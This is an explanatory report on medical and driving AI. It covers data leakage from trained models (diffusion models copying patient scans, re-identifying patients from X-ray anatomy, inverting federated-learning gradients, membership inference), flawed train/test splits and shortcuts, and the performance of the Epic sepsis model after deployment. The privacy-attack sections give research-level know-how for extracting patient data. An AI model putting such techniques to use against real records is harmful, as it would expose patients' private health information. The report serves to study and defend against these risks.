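The biggest increase came from using more detailed images with the same type of transformer, so model size was not the only cause. The researchers used small images in most experiments to save computing time. Hospital scans contain far more detail, and the results do not establish how much that adds to the risk. The skin dataset lacked patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat each photograph as coming from a different person.

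### Copies of patients in synthetic scans

An image-generating model can leak data more directly by producing a near-copy of someone's scan. Such copies would defeat the purpose of synthetic scans, which hospitals hope to publish in place of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained models that turn random noise into images. Their data included 242 CT scans of small regions around plaques in the heart's arteries, 904 knee MRI scans, 1,000 brain MRI scans and 10,000 chest X-rays. They generated as many synthetic images as there were training images and used a separate network to look for copies, including flipped or rotated ones.

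On average, this network classified 68.7% of the synthetic images as copies of patient scans, and it found copies of 37.2% of the training scans. How exact the copies were depended on the type of scan. Two experts examined 25 supposed copies of heart scans. One expert judged 16 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other judged 22 to be. Of 50 supposed copies of chest X-rays, the experts judged only 6 and 13 to be exact in this sense. Each expert rejected 6 X-rays as copies and found minor structural differences, such as a missing small vessel, in the remaining X-rays.

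The detector also raised false alarms. When the team compared 10,000 synthetic X-rays with real ones that had not been in the training data, the detector still flagged 5.9% of the real ones as memorised. It flagged 32.6% of the training X-rays, so most of the copying it detected was genuine. Adding flipped and slightly rotated versions of the images to the training data lowered the training X-ray rate to 5.6%, about the false alarm level. The same technique hardly helped with the heart scans, where the rate for one type of model fell only from 40.5% to 36.0%.

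When the X-ray training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 images, with the same number of passes through the data, the number of memorised images rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, but the proportion memorised fell, which lowered the risk for each patient.

Models may copy rare features more readily than common ones, just as rare cases were more exposed to membership inference. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, synthetic tumours resembled the training data more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did, although the researchers did not consider this memorisation. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that language models memorise unusual sequences of text at much higher rates than common ones.

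Dar and colleagues could recognise copies because they had the training scans. Someone who downloads a synthetic scan sees only a realistic image with no name attached, and needs another source to connect it to a person.

### Recognising a patient by the ribs

In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays belonged to the same person. They used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and tested the network on patients it had not been trained on. It was correct for 95.6% of the pairs, mostly by using the shape of the lungs and ribs. It also worked on images from other collections. A variant of the network recognised 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

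This attack takes information from a published dataset, not from a trained model. The attacker needs an X-ray of a known person, and can then search the dataset for that person's other images and the diagnoses attached to them. Removing patients' names does not prevent this, because the anatomy in an X-ray identifies the patient.

The 95.6% comes from a test in which half the pairs matched. In a search of the whole collection, nearly all the images would belong to other people, and the network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. One search could therefore produce about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works better, and the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. In tests on other collections, that figure was at most 94.4%.

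### What hospitals reveal when they train together

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. These changes can contain the data used to compute them. In a simple layer of a network, the change to each weight is an error multiplied by an input value, and the change to the layer's constant term is the error alone. If the constant changes by 0.5 and two weights change by 0.1 and 0.35, dividing each weight's change by the constant's change gives the inputs, 0.2 and 0.7.

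Real updates combine many images and many layers, so the attacker has to search for images that would have produced a similar update. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) showed that this search can recover recognisable photographs from the updates of deep networks. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2023), which studied the problem with medical use in mind, found that published attacks were impractical under a common way of training, but presented a new one that worked. The attacker in such experiments must see an individual hospital's update, which the central server usually can but an ordinary user of the finished model cannot.

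Federated learning also does not prevent the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied, because that attack targets finished models. Even if patients' records never leave the hospital, someone could still infer from the model's answers that those records were used to train it.

### Leaks from driving models and from cars

There is much less evidence that driving models leak their training data. *Segmentations-Leak* (He et al., 2020) reports membership inference attacks on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The experiments used well-known collections of driving images and did not attack a production car. Membership is also less revealing here than in a cancer clinic, because learning that a street photograph helped to train a model mostly shows that a camera car once passed that spot, unless someone in the picture is recognisable.

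Drivers face a more immediate risk from the data their cars send to manufacturers. *Der Spiegel* reported in December 2024 that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data from hundreds of thousands of electric cars accessible online, including the locations of many of them. Like a theft of hospital records, this was a failure to secure stored data. Anyone who found the files could see where a car had been without querying a model, so privacy protections in the training of a driving model would not have prevented the exposure.

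### When a leak makes a model less reliable

Memorisation can cause a wrong diagnosis even if nobody attacks the model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested this in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a September 2026 preprint that shares several authors with the seven-dataset study. They trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. Some predictions shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health. For example, if a patient's old ECGs were normal, a model trained on them could give a lower probability to a new heart attack than an otherwise similar model not trained on them.

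Most shifts were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points, and the researchers found significant shifts in ECGs recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Models trained on a patient's history detected significantly fewer cases of new conditions and appeared more accurate than they should have on unchanged ones, so an ordinary trial with mostly stable patients could hide the problem. Anonymisation makes this problem worse because a hospital can't easily find out which of its patients are in the training data and should therefore be diagnosed without the model's help.

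This is the most direct measurement in medicine of memorisation making a model less reliable, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers measured changes in sensitivity only on records already identified as affected, and they arranged the data to contain more new conditions than usual. They describe the number of extra missed diagnoses as modest. The results show that the effect exists and its direction, but they don't establish how often it would harm a patient.

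Leaked data could also help an attacker build a stand-in model and practise on it before attacking the real one. Membership inference alone would help little, since the attacker already has the record. Reconstructed scans or a stolen model would be more useful. For cars, there is only indirect evidence of how much this practice helps. Sign-hiding attacks that researchers developed on public detectors rarely worked on production cars, but a stand-in built from a manufacturer's own data might match the real system more closely. None of the medical or driving experiments described so far measured how much leaked data improves an attack.

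Defending a model against manipulation can increase leakage. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that robust training made membership inference more successful, in some cases increasing the attacker's advantage over guessing severalfold. Robust training requires the model to give the same answer for a training image and for many slightly altered versions of it. This can fit the model more closely to the training images and widen the gap between its confidence on those images and on others. The experiments used faces, pictures of clothing and small photographs, so the size of the effect in medical scans or driving scenes is unknown.

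### What protection costs

Differentially private training limits each record's influence and adds random noise, which obscures the signal most when it comes from few patients. If one disease has 2,000 patients in the data and another has 20, the first can contribute up to a hundred times as much to a model update, while the noise is the same for both. Patients with the rarer disease may also be among the most exposed to membership inference, so the model may lose the most accuracy for the patients who most need the protection.

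Medical studies partly support this. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar et al., 2021) found that private training sharply reduced accuracy on health data, and that predictions depended disproportionately on large demographic groups. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh et al., 2024) found that private training lowered accuracy but mostly did not worsen differences by age or sex. It also found signs of larger losses for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

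Ziller and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that even a very large privacy budget, which means very little noise, could prevent attackers from reconstructing images, with a negligible loss in the model's performance. They concluded that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. But reconstructing a scan is much harder than inferring whether it was in the training data, and a large budget gives almost no proven protection against this easier attack, called membership inference. Knolle and colleagues found that stopping membership inference took stronger protection than researchers had previously thought.

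Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers single records or whole patients. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) reported that leakage increased when an attacker combined one patient's records. In the memorisation preprint, protecting single records still left many predictions shifted, even at a strict budget of ε = 1. Protecting whole patients left at most two later records affected. The researchers did this by keeping only one record per patient, which cut one ECG training set from 475,512 records to 146,332. The models became less accurate, partly because of the noise and partly because they had much less data. Physics World (2026) reports that few hospitals and clinics have adopted such tools.

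Encryption has a different cost. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, so it can combine hospitals' updates without reading them. Yüksel (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, tested it on a public ECG dataset divided among simulated hospitals:

| How the hospitals divide the data | Accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
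| Different patients, same measurements | 97.8% | 30% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 99.9% | 456% |
| Some hospitals divide the patients, another holds ECG features for all of them | 98.2% | 58% |
| A mixed division in which one participant also runs the server and holds the diagnoses | 97.1% | 1,200% |

Accuracy was 98.5% with all the data in one place. One of the encrypted arrangements scored higher, which encryption cannot explain, so the arrangements probably differed in other ways too. The computing requirements are more informative. They range from modestly above the original amount of work to thirteen times that amount, depending on which hospital holds which data. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* predicts that the messier data and networks of real hospitals will increase these requirements.

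This encryption keeps the server from reading the updates during training, but it doesn't change what outsiders can learn from the finished model's answers. Hospitals could use thirteen times the computation and still release a model that lets an outsider work out whose ECGs they used to train it, unless they also add differential privacy or restrict who can query the model.

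## Audits that find test data leaking into training

A model that memorises patients' records from its training data puts their privacy at risk. If the same patients appear in the test data, this evaluation leakage also makes the model's score too high.

Suppose a model memorised the answers to 80% of its test cases during training and is right on 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 92%, but its accuracy on new cases is only 60%. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. A second model that memorised only half the answers but is right on 80% of the other cases scores 90%, so a hospital choosing by score would buy the first model, even though the second is more accurate on new cases.

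### How the test gets into the training

The most common mistake is splitting the data carelessly. Developers often cut a three-dimensional brain scan into flat slices, then divide the slices at random between the training and test sets. Neighbouring slices of one brain look almost the same, so the test set contains many near-copies of training images. Driving data has a similar problem if both sets include footage of the same junction from different drives.

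Preparing the data before splitting it can also leak test data into training. When ill patients are rare, developers sometimes duplicate their images to balance the classes. Suppose they make five copies of each of these images, then move a random fifth of the data into the test set. Each copy in the test set has a duplicate in the training set unless the other four copies also landed in the test set, which happens about once in 600 times. Using the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model will rely on also causes leakage, because the choice reflects the test answers.

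Leakage can occur when an input reveals the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Such a model would score well but be useless for anyone not yet diagnosed. A language model can also be trained on the test questions, if they were on a web page that the developer collected.

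### Hundreds of affected studies

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported data leakage and found 22, which covered 294 affected studies in 17 scientific fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on the list found problems in 39 of 50 radiology studies, and another found them in 3 of 15 medical studies.

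These figures don't give a rate for science as a whole. Almost a quarter of the 648 studies come from a single review of legal research, and reviewers may be more likely to audit a field when they suspect problems. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some errors, and Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound.

They also reanalysed studies that claimed complex models were much better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. Papers in prestigious journals can have leaks too. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in the two researchers' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

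### The same brain on both sides of the split

Changing only the split between training and test data shows most clearly how much a bad split can inflate a score. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three image networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Half the people in each dataset were ill, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The ranges below cover the three networks.

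| Dataset | Accuracy, split by patient | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people (OASIS) | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, 200 people (ADNI) | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, 34 people | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row is the most telling because Yagis and colleagues labelled each person "ill" or "healthy" at random, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. The networks still scored about 95% when slices of the same brain were in both the training and test sets. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, a model that recognised about 90% of the slices and guessed the rest would get that score.

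Shrinking the Alzheimer's dataset from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy with the patient-level split but slightly raised average accuracy with the slice-level split. A small study that splits its data by slice could therefore report better results than a large study that splits by patient.

At least one published result fits this pattern closely. An earlier team, whose code split the data by slice, had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people. Yagis and colleagues used a similar network and got about 97% when they split by slice, but 66% when they split by patient. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* reports a failed replication of another model, in which accuracy came closer to the published figures only after the researchers split by slice. Even then, it reached about 80% on one comparison for which the original paper had reported 99.99%, so this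 kind of leakage may not explain the whole gap.

Leakage is difficult to rule out in other studies. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of images. Few of those that used the usual type of image network reported keeping each patient's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Brain-wave studies are also vulnerable because researchers cut the recordings into short segments. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reports 99.8% accuracy at identifying Alzheimer's when segments from the same patient could appear in both sets.

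### COVID-19 models that learned the hospital

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans or predict how ill a patient would become. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 papers, excluded those that were irrelevant or described their methods too poorly, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They concluded that none of the 61 had produced a model of potential clinical use.

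Some of the problems came from test images leaking into training. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and people combined these collections and redistributed them under new names as what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets. The makers of one such dataset merged several others without noticing that one of them already contained another. A developer could then train on one collection and test on a supposedly separate one that included the same images. In one paper, the "external" test data included both of the datasets used for training.

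But the models could also score well without seeing any test image in advance. Sixteen of the 61 papers used pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five as a comparison group. A model trained to separate these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 may learn to tell children from adults. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the collected data but has little to do with the disease.

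DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to find out what they had learned. As in several earlier studies, the COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis. The researchers kept each patient's X-rays together in either the training set or the test set. The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

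The models relied partly on the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Moving the shoulders higher in another image, where they usually appear in positive images, also raised the odds. The researchers then trained models on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, which should have reduced such differences. These models also did much worse on outside data.

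A shortcut isn't leakage in the narrow sense, because no test image or answer has reached the model. It misleads in the same way, though, because the test images have the same markers and shoulder positions as the training images. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, to include any false relationship created by collecting, sampling or preparing the data, and they would count some of these cases. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because splitting the data by patient stops a model from being tested on people it has already seen but leaves the shortcut in place.

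### Medical exams in the training text

Medical exam questions are a popular test for language models, and they easily leak into training data. Copies of the questions, answer keys and discussions among students circulate on the web, where developers gather much of their training text. The developers of leading models do not publish that text, so outsiders usually can't search it and have to infer leakage from the model's answers.

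One way to check for leakage is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can recite the rest. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reported no sign from this test that GPT-4 had memorised material from the American medical licensing exam. This is only partly reassuring, since a model could remember the answer to a question without being able to reproduce its wording.

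Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in test questions with "none of the other answers", and the models became less accurate, some of them much less. That suggests the models relied to some extent on familiar answers, but it doesn't prove that the questions had leaked into training. The new option may be harder to choose even for someone who knows the medicine, because it requires ruling out all the others.

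A better test would use questions written after the model's training ended and compare them with older questions of equal difficulty. If a model answered 92% of the old questions correctly and 60% of the new ones, leakage would be a likely cause. The new questions would have to stay private, since publishing them would let later models train on them.

### Driving benchmarks with familiar streets

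Developers of driving software depend on a few public collections of recordings. They use them for tasks such as online mapping, in which a model draws the lanes, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors, without a stored map. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) found that about 85% of the test images in nuScenes were taken within 5 metres of a training image, compared with about 42% in Argoverse 2, a larger collection. The creators of these collections had put different drives in the training and test sets but allowed the locations to overlap, which was reasonable for their original purpose of detecting and tracking moving objects.

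Lilja and colleagues then divided the data by location and retrained the models. MapTRv2, one of the leading camera-based methods, scored as follows on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely the predicted lines match the real ones:

| How training and test places are related | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, with overlapping places | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate places in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
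| Different cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On one street, a model trained on the original split correctly drew a road edge that was hidden in every camera image. The edge could hardly be inferred from those images, so the model had probably memorised the location from its training data.

The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, so the old scores were still of some use for comparing them, but they were less useful for making design decisions. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test locations did not overlap. A team that relied on the original split would have mistaken better recall of familiar streets for a large improvement in mapping new ones.

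Whether the overlap counts as leakage depends on what the developer claims. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception if the same overlap will occur in use, which is nearly true of a robotaxi that serves only the streets it trained on. But online mapping is supposed to work without a stored map, and a model that reproduces a memorized road could be wrong after roadworks.

### Planners that barely need to look

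Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a different flaw in how researchers used nuScenes. In open-loop testing, a planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and researchers compare it with the path the human driver took in the recording. The planner never drives the car, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next.

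The researchers built a simple planner, Ego-MLP, that had no camera input. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with VAD and UniAD, two much more complex systems that also use cameras:

| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions with other road users | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
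| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Always straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A planner with no view of the road did about as well on the usual measures (the first two columns of figures) as the best systems that had one. In nearly three-quarters of the recordings the car is going straight, so its current motion is a good guide to its path over the next three seconds. VAD also relied on the car's current motion. Blanking its cameras increased the average distance between its path and the human driver's by only 9 cm, while halving the speed reported to it increased that distance to more than 3 metres.

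Giving a planner the car's speed does not leak test data, since a real car knows its own speed. An earlier planner of this type had also received the human driver's past path, which Li and colleagues removed as a possible leak. The test is too easy, and its measures miss important errors. Li and colleagues therefore added the road-edge measure, on which Ego-MLP did worse than VAD and UniAD. The new measure also showed a drawback of an optional step in UniAD that adjusts the path to avoid other road users. In one version, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that hit the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

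The road-edge measure also has a weakness, because a planner can score well on it by barely moving. When the researchers gave VAD input indicating that the car was stationary, it planned almost no movement and got an excellent score for keeping off the kerb.

### What an audit can prove, and how to repair the test

An audit can show that a published score is unsupported, but not that the system is bad. According to Princeton University's list, a claim may still be true, or may hold in narrower circumstances than first stated. The corrected score isn't conclusive either, because auditors usually have to retrain a model to test it fairly, so the new score belongs to a different model. Yagis and colleagues admit that their networks overfitted and that better training might have narrowed the gap. Another team they cite got 79% on Alzheimer's scans with a patient-level split, compared with 66–70%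 for Yagis and colleagues.

Splitting data by patient or place takes little effort and fixes the most obvious leak. Checklists can remind researchers to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions about possible leaks, and *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) reports that 19 researchers have recommended 32 practices for using machine learning in science. But an outsider can verify the answers on such a form only if the data and code are available, and only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers published their code.

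Testing on data from another hospital can expose shortcuts that a patient-level split misses. Only 13 of the COVID-19 papers did this, including the one whose outside data contained its training data. Even a genuine outside test can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found some of the same differences in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so part of the remaining performance on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts. They recommend also checking which parts of an image affect the model's answer.

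Auditors can also test the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular shortcuts. These models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the shortcuts that the detectors were built to find.

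A prospective trial is a stronger test because researchers fix the model before recruiting patients, so the new scans cannot have been in the training data. It can also measure whether the model changes treatment or outcomes, which no split of old data can do. But if the trial takes place in the hospital that supplied the training data, the old shortcuts may still work, and the model may have memorised returning patients. The closest equivalent for a driving planner is to let it control a car, so that its choices affect what happens next. Simulators make that safe, but Li and colleagues caution that simulated sensor images and road users still differ from real ones.

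## How medical AI has performed after deployment

Once a hospital starts using a model, researchers can compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. They have done this most often with the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells to many American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

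### An alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

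It therefore flagged 843 cases correctly, about 12% of its 6,971 alerts. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of these patients anyway. Staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of those 183.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and an antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. The model that predicted high blood pressure from patients' blood pressure drugs had a similar problem. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use, but he did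 not call its analysis wrong. The model may therefore not have deteriorated, and may never have been good at warning doctors about sepsis they didn't already suspect.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. The company also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is a real benefit for one hospital in less than a year. But the model already missed two-thirds of the cases, and raising the threshold would have made it miss more. Changing the threshold also does not affect the AUROC.

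The Michigan result was typical of outside evaluations. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 such evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the evaluations covered its first-generation models.

### The revised model

The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had just started using it. For comparison, they set the threshold at each system so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases:

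| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the researchers' results were consistent with the developer's figures. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier definition of sepsis. The new version's AUROC was still at least 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version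 in August 2025.

A score threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't simply copy its neighbour's settings. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their first blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that detects 60% of the remaining cases there detects only about 42% of the total.

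False alarms are still common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. The researchers suggest silencing repeat alerts for a patient, for example for eight hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a Boston hospital group, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. Checking the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts.

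Other hour-to-hour evaluations found better performance, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours in the four health systems. Those systems had adapted the model to their own patients, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version. The systems also averaged the results for each hour after admission instead of pooling all the scores. It isn't clear how much each difference matters.

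The choice of patients can also inflate a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the revised model on 198,494 visits to another Boston group, Mass General Brigham, and found an AUROC of 0.89. In about two-thirds of these visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were presumably easy to rank below those who did. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, for whom a warning matters more.

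### When the same model meets fewer ill patients

At MetroHealth, the model ranked patients best and had its highest specificity, but a larger share of its flags were correct in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

A model's alerts can also become less reliable within one hospital if it is extended to wards where fewer patients are ill. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity starts on a ward where 10% of patients are ill. For every 1,000 patients, it flags 170, of whom 80 (47%) are ill. The hospital then extends the same model to all its wards, where only 2% of patients are ill. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model now flags 114 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 16 (14%) are ill.

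In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, because the new patients differ in other ways besides how often they are ill. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions at once. By the arithmetic above, the higher rate of sepsis should have raised the share of correct alerts in these hospitals, but patients with sepsis were probably harder to distinguish from the others, since someone with cancer can have abnormal blood results without having sepsis.

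### Other reasons for decline

An imaging model's performance depends on the machine that makes the image. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, lists new scanners and changed scanning protocols among the causes of declining performance, along with changes in patients and clinical practice. A new scanner may produce sharper or brighter images of the same anatomy. A radiologist adjusts within a few days, but a model with fixed weights keeps applying what it learned from the old images.

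Software updates can have the same effect with less warning, because the machine looks no different. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound scans of tissue stiffness. Some performed well on images from the updated software, and others generalised poorly.

Changes in clinical practice are harder to classify as a failure of the model. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the right answer changes even though the patients and their test results do not. Dutta and colleagues measured how large such a change could be by comparing one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis:

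| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| The definition behind US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| The US public health agency's surveillance definition | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A hospital that switched from the second definition to the third would immediately record a fall of 0.09. Retraining on the new definition might help, but a software fault would not have caused the fall.

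The last cause is that using the model changes the records against which it is judged. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organ function has worsened. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. If that patient's organ function had already worsened for another reason, the record now shows sepsis and the alert looks correct. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts would have counted as correct without this effect, and another 10 lead staff to order cultures and antibiotics for such patients. The measured share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%, although the model is no better at recognising sepsis. A useful alert can also be recorded as a false alarm, if it leads to early treatment that stops an infection from becoming sepsis. A developer who retrains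 the model on that record teaches it not to give such alerts.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the first kind of feedback may have inflated their results. This is less likely because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version. The Boston results are stronger evidence against inflation, because no clinician at Mass General Brigham saw the scores, and the AUROC there, 0.89, is within the range at the other four systems.

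### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Few studies have directly measured whether medical AI declines over time. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model weekly from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. That is reassuring for a model trained on the previous year's data, but less than six months is short compared with how long hospitals use such systems.

Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets came from several fields, so *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will decline. Hospitals are starting to collect their own evidence. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors the 17 radiology algorithms it has developed and deployed, and note that few others have reported practical experience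 with such monitoring.

A hospital can't measure a model's accuracy until it knows the correct diagnoses. For sepsis, that usually takes hours or days. A missed tumour may stay unknown until the patient develops symptoms or has another scan. Suppose a scanner update lowers a cancer model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital scans 10 patients with cancer a month, and missed cancers come to light a year later. The hospital would have to wait a year for the first informative cases. It would then see two misses a month instead of one, which could easily be chance at first. It would need about 70 cancers, or another seven months of cases, to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart. The decline would go unnoticed for about 19 months, and in that time the model would miss about 19 more cancers than expected.

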